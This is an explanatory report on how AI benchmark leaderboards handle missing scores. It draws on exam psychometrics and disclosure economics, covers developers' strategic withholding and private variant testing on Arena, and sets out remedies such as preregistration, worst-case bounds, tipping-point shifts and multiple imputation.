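Exam researchers have argued for half a century about what to do when a student leaves a question blank. One option is to ignore the blank, as the ECI does with an empty cell. Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, saw that students could then get as high an ability estimate as they liked by answering only questions they were sure of. In the two-parameter model, a student who answers one question and gets it right has no finite best estimate, because raising the ability θ always makes that answer more likely.

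Scoring a blank as wrong prevents this but is too harsh on multiple-choice questions, where the student could have guessed. Lord's *Estimation of Latent Ability and Item Parameters When There Are Omitted Responses* (1974) instead proposes fractional credit, counting a blank on a question with k options as 1/k of a right answer. This is another form of the exam penalty described earlier.

Large school surveys such as PISA (the OECD's test of 15-year-olds), TIMSS (an international test of maths and science) and NAEP (the national survey of American pupils) distinguish omitted questions from questions not reached. Omitted questions are those a student skipped before answering later ones, and questions not reached are the unanswered run at the end.

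| Survey | Omitted | Not reached |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, up to 2012 | Wrong | Ignored when estimating difficulty, wrong when estimating ability |
| PISA, since 2015 | Wrong | Ignored in both steps |
| TIMSS | Wrong | Ignored when estimating difficulty, wrong when estimating ability |
| NAEP | Fractional credit on multiple-choice questions | Ignored |

TIMSS leaves unreached questions out when it estimates difficulty, because counting slow students' blanks as wrong would make questions near the end of the booklet look harder than they are. It does count them as wrong when it scores students, because a student who ran out of time still showed less than one who finished. The nearest equivalent in AI testing is an agent that uses up its turns.

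#### Modelling the tendency to answer

Another approach treats the blanks as data. Rebecca Holman and Cees Glas, in *Modelling Non-Ignorable Missing-Data Mechanisms with Item Response Theory Models* (2005), gave each student a second hidden trait, the tendency to respond, alongside ability. In a simple version, the chance that a student answers an item at all is

P(answers) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ξ − c)))

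where ξ (xi) is the student's response tendency and c is how strongly the item invites skipping. The model estimates ξ and θ together, along with the correlation between them. If the correlation is zero, the blanks carry no information about ability. If it is 0.5, a student whose response tendency is one standard deviation below average has an expected ability half a standard deviation below average, before anyone looks at the answers.

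Norman Rose, Matthias von Davier and Xueli Xu applied models of this kind to PISA data in *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data with Item Response Theory* (2010). They also examined a simpler alternative that uses each student's answer rate to help predict ability.

These models still assume that, among students with the same ability and the same response tendency, skipping a question is unrelated to whether the student would have got it right. That assumption fails when students skip exactly the questions they can't do.

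Alexander Robitzsch pressed this objection in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* (2021). He compared several treatments on the PISA 2018 maths data, including a more general model by Robert Mislevy and Pao-Kuei Wu in which skipping can depend on the answer the student would have given. For most countries, scoring blanks as wrong fitted the data better than the response-tendency model did. Skipping depended much more strongly on the unseen answer on questions where students wrote their own answers than on multiple-choice questions. The choice of treatment substantially changed country averages.

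Robitzsch's main argument, however, is that the comparison is unfair if a country can raise its average by telling students to leave hard questions blank, even if the statistical model fits the blanks in last year's data well.

Supporters of the response-tendency models reasonably reply that students leave blanks for many reasons, including boredom and lack of time, and that if every blank is scored as wrong, the score reflects those reasons as well as knowledge of maths. Scoring blanks as wrong also assumes that a student had no chance of getting a skipped question right. In *Reframing Rankings in Educational Assessments* (2021), Steffi Pohl, Esther Ulitzsch and Matthias von Davier argue for reporting ability and test-taking behaviour separately, so that readers can see why two countries differ.

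Robitzsch's argument seems stronger for AI leaderboards than for PISA, because a developer gains customers from a high ranking and can look at a result before leaving it out. The 15-year-olds who take PISA gain nothing from a high score and usually don't know what they would have answered to a question they skipped. But the exam practice of scoring blanks as wrong doesn't easily apply to unreported benchmarks, because a developer may never have run the missing test, whereas every student saw the question they skipped.

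### Which of these treatments AI evaluators have tried

AI evaluators already use three of these treatments for single questions. Plain accuracy scores a declined answer as wrong, accuracy on attempted items ignores it, and the penalty rule gives it fractional credit in the version where declining earns t. When evaluators link models, they mostly ignore gaps. The ECI and Zhu's scale ignore missing results for whole benchmarks. The fitting method by Qu and colleagues ignores missing answers to single items, since it sums errors only over the available answers.

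None of these three linking methods includes a response-tendency trait. Adding one would be easiest to try on declined answers, because testers have a full record of which model declined which question. But the correlation between response tendency and ability might be weak, because training strongly affects how often a model declines. On SimpleQA, for example, GPT-5-mini declined far more often than o4-mini, although the two were about equally accurate when told to guess. Testers can also insist on an answer in a second run, which exam boards can't do.

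For unreported benchmarks, the trait would probably mainly reflect an AI system's age and fame, because well-known recent systems have the most scores. It would also miss the most worrying case, in which a developer publishes nine results out of ten and withholds the worst. The system would have a high response tendency, so the statistical model would hardly adjust the system's estimated ability. Mislevy and Wu's approach allows for that case, but the analyst has to assume how strongly publication depends on the hidden score and can't learn this from the table alone.

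### When one ability number stands for several skills

Linking works best if models that are good at one thing are good at everything, and to a large extent they are. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) built capability scores from the results of individual agent tasks on 30 benchmarks, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the ECI's.

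But the exceptions, which a withheld score can hide, follow a pattern. In the Rosetta Stone data, Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photo was taken. Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for maths and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a maths ECI of 160 means the model does as well in maths as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Lee gives these figures for two leading models of autumn 2026:

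| | General ECI | Software engineering ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2 points overall but trails it by 3 in software engineering. Astra's maths ECI was 170, a record at the time. If the table held all of Fable 5.1's scores but only Astra's software engineering scores, the two would be about level at 164. If it held all of Astra's scores but only Fable 5.1's software engineering scores, Fable 5.1 would lead by a point. This can happen even when every score is correct, because missing results can make two models' ability numbers reflect different mixes of skills, and the formula treats them as measuring the same thing.

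Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. Someone choosing a coding assistant should therefore look at the software engineering index, if the model has one. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a domain before it publishes a domain score, so some models with a general ECI have none.

An index could also estimate several abilities per model, but that needs much fuller data. If it estimated four abilities for a model with four scores, it would have as many unknowns as results for that model, even before it estimated anything about the tests.

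Answers to individual questions can reveal differences between models that don't show up even in their scores for a single subject. Luo and colleagues studied 1,348 models on the 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Two versions of the Mistral 7B model differed by only 17 right answers overall. On questions about humorous misspellings of names, one was about 30 percentage points better when the right answer was option A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was option C. Luo and colleagues then estimated how much of each model's score came from doing better on some answer options than on others, and removed that part. Two models that had been 14 right answers apart moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions.

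## What each rule leads developers to report

A leaderboard's rule for handling missing scores also affects which scores go missing, because developers can read the rule before they decide which results to publish. The treatments compared so far assume that the set of missing scores is fixed.

### When hiding a score pays

When a developer's model scores x on a test, the leaderboard enters x if the developer publishes the result and a fill value v if not. A developer that wants the highest possible composite score will therefore publish x if it is above v and withhold it if it is below.

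Model B in the earlier example scored 88, 78 and 72 on three tests and 50 on a fourth, where the other two models averaged 59. These are the thresholds for its fourth score:

| Rule | A developer gains by withholding | Threshold for B's 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the test and reweight | Any score below the average of the model's other published scores | 79.3 |
| Fill with the column average | Any score below the average of the other models' published scores | 59 |
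| Blend the two averages equally | Any score below the blend | 69.2 |
| Predict from the other scores | Any score below the prediction | 62.5 |
| Aggregate partial rankings | Any result in the lower half of the published ranking | The middle place |
| Link the tests | Any score that implies a lower ability than the model's other scores do | The score its other results imply |
| Fill with zero | Nothing, if scores can't be negative | 0 |
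| Require full coverage | Nothing, unless no rank is better than a low one | None |

Under every rule except the last two, B's developer does better by hiding the 50. BenchLM claimed that its blended fill made full disclosure the dominant strategy, meaning a developer's best choice whatever its rivals did. B is a counterexample for any choice of weights, because both averages in the blend are above 50.

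To ensure that developers never lose by publishing a result, the fill value must be at or below the worst possible score, which isn't always zero. AA-Omniscience scores can be as low as −100, and few of the first models scored above zero. With a fill value of zero, developers of the other models would have lost nothing by withholding their results. The organiser would have to enter −100 for missing results or convert the scores to a scale that starts at zero.

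The thresholds also change as developers respond to them. Under reweighting, once B's developer has hidden the 50, hiding the 72 raises B's average from 79.3 to 83, because 72 is below the average of the other two scores. Hiding the 78 as well raises it to 88 and leaves B with a perfect record on its one published test. A minimum coverage rule stops this process early, but developers still choose which tests to publish to meet the minimum.

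Filling in missing scores with the column average can fail even more completely, because it can lead every developer except the one with the best model to withhold its score. Suppose five models would score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a test. The developer of the weakest model withholds its 50 and gets 75, the average of the other four. Without the 60, the average would be 80, so the next developer withholds that score too. The developers of the next two models withhold the 70 and then the 80 for the same reason. The leaderboard then credits all five models with 90, so the test no longer affects the ranking and the developer of the best model gets no advantage from its higher score. Aggregating partial rankings leads to the same result, because each time the developers of the lower half withhold their scores, some of the remaining models become the new lower half.

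Prediction and linking give developers another reason to withhold a poor result. Both use a model's published scores to estimate its missing ones, so one low score can lower several estimates.

### When silence counts as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached the opposite conclusion in separate 1981 papers, arguing that sellers who know the quality of their goods will end up disclosing everything. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out the steps of this "unravelling" argument, which also applies to the five models.

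Suppose readers know that all five developers ran the test. If nobody publishes, readers expect each model to have scored 70, so the developers with 90 and 80 publish. Readers then know that the three unpublished scores are the lowest, with an average of 60, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The remaining two scores average 55, so the developer with 60 also publishes. Readers can then work out that the last score is 50, whether or not its developer publishes it.

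Developers publish all five scores here, but would publish almost none of the same scores under the column average. This is because these readers judge a model with a missing score by the other models with missing scores, whereas the column average fills in the missing score using only published ones.

The argument holds only if developers can't lie about their scores and can publish them at no cost, and readers know that the test was run. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers often keep quiet about information such as earnings forecasts even when rivals couldn't exploit it. His answer was that investors can't be sure the manager has any information. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes how sellers with bad enough news can then hide among sellers who have no news.

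The effect is easy to calculate for a test. Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that there is an 80% chance that a developer has a score. Let t be the value that readers assign to a silent model. Developers with scores below t withhold them, so there are two groups of silent models:

- The 20% that nobody tested would average 0.5.
- A share of 0.8t have a hidden score, and these average t/2.

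If readers are right on average, t equals the mean of the two groups together:

t = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8t × t/2) / (0.2 + 0.8t)

This simplifies to 4t² + 2t − 1 = 0, which gives t ≈ 0.31. Developers hide scores below 0.31. About 45% of the models have no reported score, and the developer is hiding a score for slightly more than half of those.

For other chances, t = √q / (1 + √q), where q is the chance that no score exists:

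| Chance that a score exists | Fair fill value |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.41 |

Even a 1% chance that nobody ran the test lets developers hide the worst 9% of scores.

The value of 0.31 is fair only on average. It is too high for the models whose hidden scores average 0.15, and too low for the untested models, which would average 0.5. If the organiser enters 0 instead, developers will publish every score they have, but this penalises those who never ran the test. No single fill value can avoid this trade-off, so the organiser has to find out who ran the test.

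Developers also leave out good scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, where leading models now score close to the maximum. The Indian models in the study do best on these two tests. Treating a missing score as the worst result would put them far ahead of GPT-5.6 on MMLU, which would be clearly wrong. Organisers should retire such tests before applying that rule.

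Real buyers are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that unravelling is often incomplete because sellers delay bad news, bury it or make their products hard to compare. Before nutrition labels became compulsory, makers of healthier foods tended to disclose voluntarily, while makers of less healthy foods often didn't. Compulsory disclosure has side effects, though. Public report cards on healthcare providers influenced patients' choices, but also led providers to select patients by risk.

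### Rules that remove the reason to hide

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies how to make accept-or-reject decisions when applicants can leave out unfavourable information. Its main example is American college admissions. Many applicants take both the SAT and the ACT, see their scores and then decide whether to send one or both. The college can't tell someone who hid a bad SAT score from someone who never took the SAT. At a test-optional college, which requires neither test, an applicant can hide both scores.

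A decision rule is called truthful if leaving something out never improves the outcome. Suppose a college would like to accept applicants with a high ACT score and no SAT score, but reject those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. Applicants in the second group can omit their SAT scores and look like the first group. The college then has to accept both groups or reject both, so it will make some mistakes it could have avoided if applicants were honest.

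Krishnaswamy and colleagues propose three ways to build a truthful rule:

- **MINCUT** considers every combination of reported and missing values in the training data. It divides them into accepted and rejected with as few errors as possible, but it may never accept a partial record and reject the complete one. It is optimal if the true distribution of applicants is known, but otherwise it can overfit.
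- **HC**, short for hill-climbing, uses several ordinary classifiers. Each requires a particular set of information and rejects anyone who lacks part of it. An applicant gets in if any one of them says yes. The method retrains each classifier on the cases that all the others reject, and repeats this until the errors stop falling.
- **IC-LR** is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted values and accepts totals above a cut-off. No value or weight may be negative, and a missing value counts as zero, so reporting something can never lower the total.

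They tested these methods on four sets of credit applications after deleting a random 20% of the values, to imitate innocent gaps. The comparison method filled gaps with the average or most common value and then ran an ordinary logistic regression. Half of the applicants in each set deserved credit, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the results with four pieces of information per applicant, sorted into ranges:

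| Data | MINCUT | HC | IC-LR | Average fill, honest applicants | Average fill, strategic applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 78.9% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 79.9% | 76.2% |
| Germany | 62.9% | 64.1% | 65.1% | 65.2% | 57.7% |
| Poland | 69.2% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 71.9% | 63.1% |
| Taiwan | 64.9% | 65.0% | 64.6% | 68.6% | 54.1% |

The truthful methods were at most 4 points less accurate than the average fill when applicants were honest, and 3 to 11 points more accurate when applicants hid what hurt them. This advantage was larger with all the available information included. On the Polish data, IC-LR was right 77.3% of the time, while the average fill fell from 78.3% with honest applicants to 50.3% with strategic ones.

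The truthful methods can fail too. Without the sorting into ranges, MINCUT did no better than guessing on the Polish data, and neither did IC-LR on the Taiwanese data. In that version of the test, the average fill also still performed well against strategic applicants in the Australian and Polish data. Krishnaswamy and colleagues explain that the filled-in values there happened to count against applicants, so applicants had little reason to hide anything.

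On a leaderboard, a rule is truthful if publishing another result never lowers a model's composite score. Counting missing results as zero meets this condition, and IC-LR does essentially this. The counterpart of HC would define a few fixed groups of tests, average each group only for models with complete results in it, and give each model its best average. This would help developers who can afford to run only one group, but a model that is good at one thing could outrank a better all-rounder.

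A leaderboard organiser also has a harder job than the college in these experiments. Krishnaswamy and colleagues trained their methods on honest past records, but public AI scores already reflect developers' choices about what to report.

### Publishing the best of many

Developers can choose between versions of a model as well as between tests. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where users compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. Using comparisons collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard. Developers saw the private results and could release any variant. According to the paper's conference abstract, the one model that went public after 27 private tests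 took second place.

Part of the gain from this practice is luck. If N variants are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of s, the best of the N scores will on average be too high by

- 0.56 × s for 2 variants
- 1.5 × s for 10 variants
- 2.0 × s for 27 variants
- 2.2 × s for 50 variants.

Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

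#### What Arena replied

Arena's first response, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, was that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. This doesn't answer the criticism, because the developer can release the variant with the highest score.

In a later, fuller reply, Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical models overlap, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes the better of two noisy scores benefits from that noise.

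Arena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing and reported about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage but about 100 points for ten in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena explains that such figures depend entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose. Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants and real voting data, and got a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. That implies a standard error of about 5 points, so testing 27 variants would produce a gain of about 10 points.

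Arena also argued that if the variants really differ, helping a developer find the best one is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable for Arena's own ranking, since voters do prefer the winning variant. But a developer with 27 attempts has a better chance of finding such a variant than a rival with one, and the winner may be a model that few people use. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the publicly available version.

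A developer could even pick a different variant for each benchmark in a table. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If one variant scores 80 in maths and 60 in coding, and another scores 60 in maths and 80 in coding, the developer can report 80 for both. Each score is accurate, but neither variant achieved both.

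#### The later policy

Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, allows all developers to test several variants before release if capacity permits. Arena shares the results with them privately, and developers can withdraw a variant early. If a variant then goes public, its score is preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop, and it will publish the score.

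The fresh votes correct for luck if they carry enough weight. If 3,000 new votes replaced the 3,000 private ones, the 11-point gain would disappear on average, but if Arena pooled the two sets, about half of it would remain. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of all private scores and a limit on variants, such as three at a time. The policy includes neither, so readers still can't see how many attempts a developer made.

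Fixed benchmarks get no new votes, but an organiser can get a similar effect by choosing the winner on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half. Xu and colleagues did this 200 times for each of 14 benchmarks. On average, the leader's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points. On SWE-bench Verified, they think luck inflates the leading score by 0.9 points. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

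### What release posts leave out

Arena had records of its private tests. For ordinary benchmarks, outsiders usually have only the developers' announcements, which show how much choice developers have but not how they use it. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed releases by six large developers between October 2025 and October 2026. The 39 releases that included any public coding benchmark together reported results on 26 different benchmarks.

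Scores from other sources rarely help. *Evaluation Cards* found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in its database. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over its past two editions. Outside audits don't necessarily fill the gap, since developers' reports often mention them only vaguely, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

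The best evidence on developers' motives comes from a related subject, the reporting of social impacts. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, graded 186 release reports on how thoroughly they covered matters such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Meta had reported in detail on bias for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release, so inability can't fully explain the sparse reporting.

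Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at developers. One said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies "just don't report anything" to avoid looking bad. Another said that developers often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by law. Others blamed a lack of staff and of good tests. These interviews are direct testimony that some non-reporting is strategic, but they concern social impacts, where a good result wins few customers. Developers have more reason to publish capability scores. None of these studies found a developer that had run a capability benchmark and suppressed a bad result, and the comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found no significant sign of it.

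### Taking the choice away

The most reliable remedy is for the evaluator to run the tests and publish every result. Developers then can't withhold scores, and the organiser can fill the remaining gaps with a sensible value without encouraging anyone to create more. But the evaluator needs money and access to the models, and may have a conflict of interest if developers pay for the work.

Keeping benchmark questions secret also helps, though perhaps not on every benchmark. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI developers, customers and evaluators in which developers' published scores could only go up. Switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast.

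**Fixing the suite in advance.** An organiser can announce the tests, settings and scoring rules before the models exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports a study that did this. On 25 March 2026, after trials on 14 existing models, the researchers registered their datasets, 11 configurations and exclusion rules. They also registered the criteria for including future models, which had to be mid-tier chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released after that date. Six models qualified, and the researchers ran the registered tests on all of them. For a leaderboard, this stops the organiser and the developers from choosing tests after seeing the scores. The suite will become outdated, so the organiser should replace it on dates set in advance.

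If developers had to register each test before running it, readers would know which silent developers had a score. In Dye's terms, the chance that a score exists would be known to be 100% for a registered test and 0% for an unregistered one. The organiser could then enter the worst possible score for a registered test without a result and a neutral estimate for an unregistered test. This would lead to unravelling, in which developers report every score above the worst possible because withholding it would leave them with a lower one.

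The weakness is that anyone can download a public benchmark, run it in private and register only if the result is good. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that firms under a duty to disclose still weigh the penalty for silence against the gain. Hiding its score of 50 gains model B 19.2 points on the fourth test under the blended rule. If an audit caught one hidden score in ten, the penalty needed to deter this would have to exceed 192 points on that test, or 48 points off B's average over all four, so removing the model from the leaderboard would be simpler.

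Registration works much better for tests with secret questions, because the organiser has to supply them and so has a record of every run. Technical schemes can also make records harder to alter. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes that evaluators commit to sealed scores on a blockchain and reveal them later. This would show when someone had sealed a score but never revealed it, though it would not detect runs that nobody recorded.

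Forecasting contests have long had to score people who answer only some of the questions. Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus add up peer scores, which measure how much better or worse a forecaster did than the others on each question. A skipped question earns 0, the same as an average forecast. This is a column-average fill, and it gives people a reason to skip questions where they expect to do worse than average.

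The rule does less harm in forecasting because forecasters have to choose which questions to answer before anyone knows the answers. They can avoid subjects they know little about, but they can't withdraw a forecast that turned out badly. A leaderboard could copy this by letting developers choose their tests only before they run them, which again requires either registration or an organiser who controls the questions.

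### What small developers can afford

Rules that penalise missing results are hardest on developers who never ran the test. If a university group can afford to run only five of a leaderboard's 20 benchmarks, and the missing results count as zero, its model will score about a quarter as much as an equally good model from a company that ran them all. Reuel and colleagues warn that reporting requirements could weigh most heavily on smaller developers and on organisations in the Global South. Outside evaluators don't make up for this because they mostly test popular models from the United States and China.

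One option is to require developers to report results on a short list of tests. BenchPress predicted the remaining results fairly well from only five tests, so a small core suite provides much of the information. But developers would then have a strong reason to train for the required tests.

It may be better for the organiser to assign each small developer a random selection of the tests, say five of the 20, and count only missing results among those five as zero. The other 15 results would be missing completely at random, so the organiser could safely estimate them from the five results and the difficulty of each test. The average would be less precise. If a model's results vary by about 10 points from test to test after allowing for difficulty, an average based on five of the 20 tests has a standard error of about 4 points, which the leaderboard should show. But the developer can't skew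 the error in its own favour, and it pays for only a quarter of the tests.

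## Testing whether a ranking survives other treatments of the gaps

Whichever rule an organiser picks, other values in the empty cells might have produced a different order. Checks that assume nothing about the missing scores are a sensible first step, because if they settle the order, no others are needed. The earlier three-model table, in which B has no published score on the fourth test, can illustrate most of the checks.

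### Worst-case bounds

The first check is to fill every gap with the lowest possible score, and then with the highest. B's three published scores add up to 238, so its average must lie between 238/4 = 59.5 and 338/4 = 84.5. The table shows that A, with an average of 75, is ahead of C, with 68.25. Both averages fall inside B's range, so B could come first, second or last.

These are worst-case bounds, which the economist Charles Manski developed into a general approach to missing data from 1989 on, according to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020). On a scale from 0 to 100, the range is as wide as the percentage of scores that are missing, here 25 points. Dominitz and Manski (2025) give an extreme case in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. In a May 2024 American election poll, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4%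 of those contacted had responded, so true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

A model's score on a 100-point scale can be bounded by filling its missing results with all 0s and then all 100s. If two models each have coverage c, their ranges separate only when their observed averages differ by more than 100 × (1 − c)/c points. That is 5.3 points at 95% coverage and 11.1 at 90%. At 50% it is 100, the largest difference possible, so the bounds can't rank two half-tested models. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys in 1953 and gave them up because they were often so conservative.

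Dominitz and Manski add weak assumptions and see how far each one narrows the range. One option is to limit how much the missing average can differ from the observed one. On the fourth test, A scored 20 points below its average on the other three, and C scored 14 below. If B's drop was between 10 and 30 points, its average over all four tests lies between 71.8 and 76.8. B then ranks ahead of C but could be above or below A.

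Another assumption would settle that order. A's 60 is the best published score on the fourth test, and a developer with a higher score would probably have published it. If so, B scored at most 60, its average is at most 74.5, and A is ahead. But this reasoning fails if B's developer never ran the test, because B could easily have scored 65 if tested. Manski warns that stronger assumptions give firmer but less trustworthy conclusions, so the organiser should print the assumption next to the range.

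### Break-even values

A range doesn't show how plausible the values inside it are. It is often more useful to state the missing score at which the order changes. For a model with published scores that add up to S and k missing scores out of n, the average missing score needed to tie with a rival's average of R is

break-even = (n × R − S) / k

For B, this gives the two values found earlier, 62 against A and 35 against C. To pass A, B would have to beat it by more than 2 points on the fourth test, a larger margin than on any of the other three. B would fall behind C only if it scored more than 23 points below C, even though it beat C by at least 7 points on each of the other tests. So B is very likely ahead of C, but whether it ranks above or below A is uncertain.

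When both models have gaps, the break-even point is a difference between two unknown scores. If A's 90 on the first test were also missing, B would lead unless B's missing score was at least 28 points below A's.

The same calculation works for test weights. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) calculates how much weight must move from tasks where the leader does well to tasks where its rival does before the lead disappears. On the three tests that A and B share, A leads by 2 points on two and trails by 2 on the third. Raising the third test's weight from 1/3 to 1/2 erases A's overall lead.

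This kind of test also works for variants that a developer tested in private. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden variants a published lead can survive. The number is higher when the variants' scores are closely correlated, because near-copies give a developer fewer chances to pick a lucky result. In their scenarios, 27 related variants raise the required lead by the same amount as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

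Yang and Chen applied this to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Even before they allowed for hidden variants, 391 of the leads lacked statistical support. Of the other three, the third-placed model's lead would lose its support if that model was the best of three or more variants. An organiser should therefore test a lead for ordinary noise first, because the break-even value doesn't matter much if the two models are already tied.

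### Shifting the predictions

The next check fills each gap with a prediction minus a shift, δ, and raises δ until the order changes. Statisticians call this delta adjustment, and they call the value of δ at which a conclusion changes the tipping point. The prediction for B's missing score was 62.5, so B loses first place to A at δ = 0.5 and second place to C at δ = 27.5. BenchPress's predictions of hidden scores were typically off by 4.6 points, so a half-point shift is well within its usual error, but a 27.5-point shift would be very unusual.

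If the organiser fills gaps pessimistically by always subtracting 10 points from the prediction, B gets 72.6 and comes second, but readers can't tell that one of its two places has a much safer margin than the other. They also have to accept the organiser's guess about how bad hidden scores are. With the tipping points, a reader who thinks developers typically hide scores 5 points below the prediction can use that figure instead.

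When many models have gaps, a common shift hurts the models with the most gaps. Suppose model P has a predicted average of 76 with 40% of its scores missing, and model Q has 75 with 10% missing. Each point of δ costs P 0.4 points and Q 0.1, so they tie at

δ = lead / difference in missing shares = 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3

If two systems are missing the same share of results, applying the same shift to both systems' filled-in scores can't change their order. But one developer may have hidden its worst results while the other had no access to some tests, so the organiser should also vary the shift by the reason for the gap. A missing result might get no shift if the test is old and nobody runs it any more, and the full shift if all the developer's rivals report that test. Similarly, in medical research, *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* examined a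 survey with incomplete HIV tests and let the shift depend on what people had said about their own HIV status.

*A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* (Eriksson, 2026) applies the check to simulated patient questionnaires. The treatment seemed to improve scores by about 1.2 points out of 100. That benefit vanished when missing patients in the treated group were assumed to score 7.2 points worse than predicted, and those in the untreated group a third of that amount worse. The check is rare even in medicine, and none of the 61 real studies that Eriksson reviewed reported a tipping point.

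Deciding which shifts are realistic is the hard part. *Change of d-irection* examines a similar problem, in which studies don't report the outcome a reviewer needs. In its example, the correct shift recovered the true effect, but the researchers already knew that effect. On a leaderboard, independent results on omitted tests could suggest a realistic shift.

#### Carrying the uncertainty into the ranking

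Even with the right shift, a single fill value treats a guess as if it were a measurement. *The Influence of Missing Data on Disabilities in Patients* notes that this makes the resulting estimates look more precise than they are. Multiple imputation avoids the problem:

1. Draw a value for each gap at random from the range of plausible values around its prediction.
2. Rank the models on the completed table.
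3. Repeat this many times.
4. Report how often each model takes each place.

For B, suppose the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which corresponds to a median error of 4.6. Combining the draws with a shift gives:

| Shift δ | Centre of the draws | B's average | B ahead of A | B ahead of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 | 75.1 | 53% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 57.5 | 73.9 | 25% | Over 99% |
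| 10 | 52.5 | 72.6 | 8% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 42.5 | 70.1 | Under 1% | 86% |
| 30 | 32.5 | 67.6 | Under 1% | 36% |

With a single fill and no shift, B would rank first. Across the draws, B ranks first only about half the time. The shift δ is still needed, because standard multiple imputation assumes that the gaps are missing at random (MAR).

If several models lack a result on the same test, the organiser should draw their missing values jointly, because a mistake about that test's difficulty would push all their scores in the same direction. Independent draws would not account for this shared error.

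Two existing methods show how a ranking could change because of ordinary sampling noise. Xu and colleagues publish a table of the probability that each model holds each rank, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) ranks the models separately in every random draw from its statistical model. A leaderboard organiser could extend either method by also drawing values for the missing scores.

### Comparing models on shared tests only

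An organiser can avoid fill values by comparing each pair of models only on tests that both took. A hard test then can't favour whichever model skipped it. *Ranking with Confidence* (2026) builds a full ranking from such comparisons. It uses the fraction of shared tests that a model wins, rather than the number, so that a model with fewer results isn't placed lower just because it had fewer chances to win.

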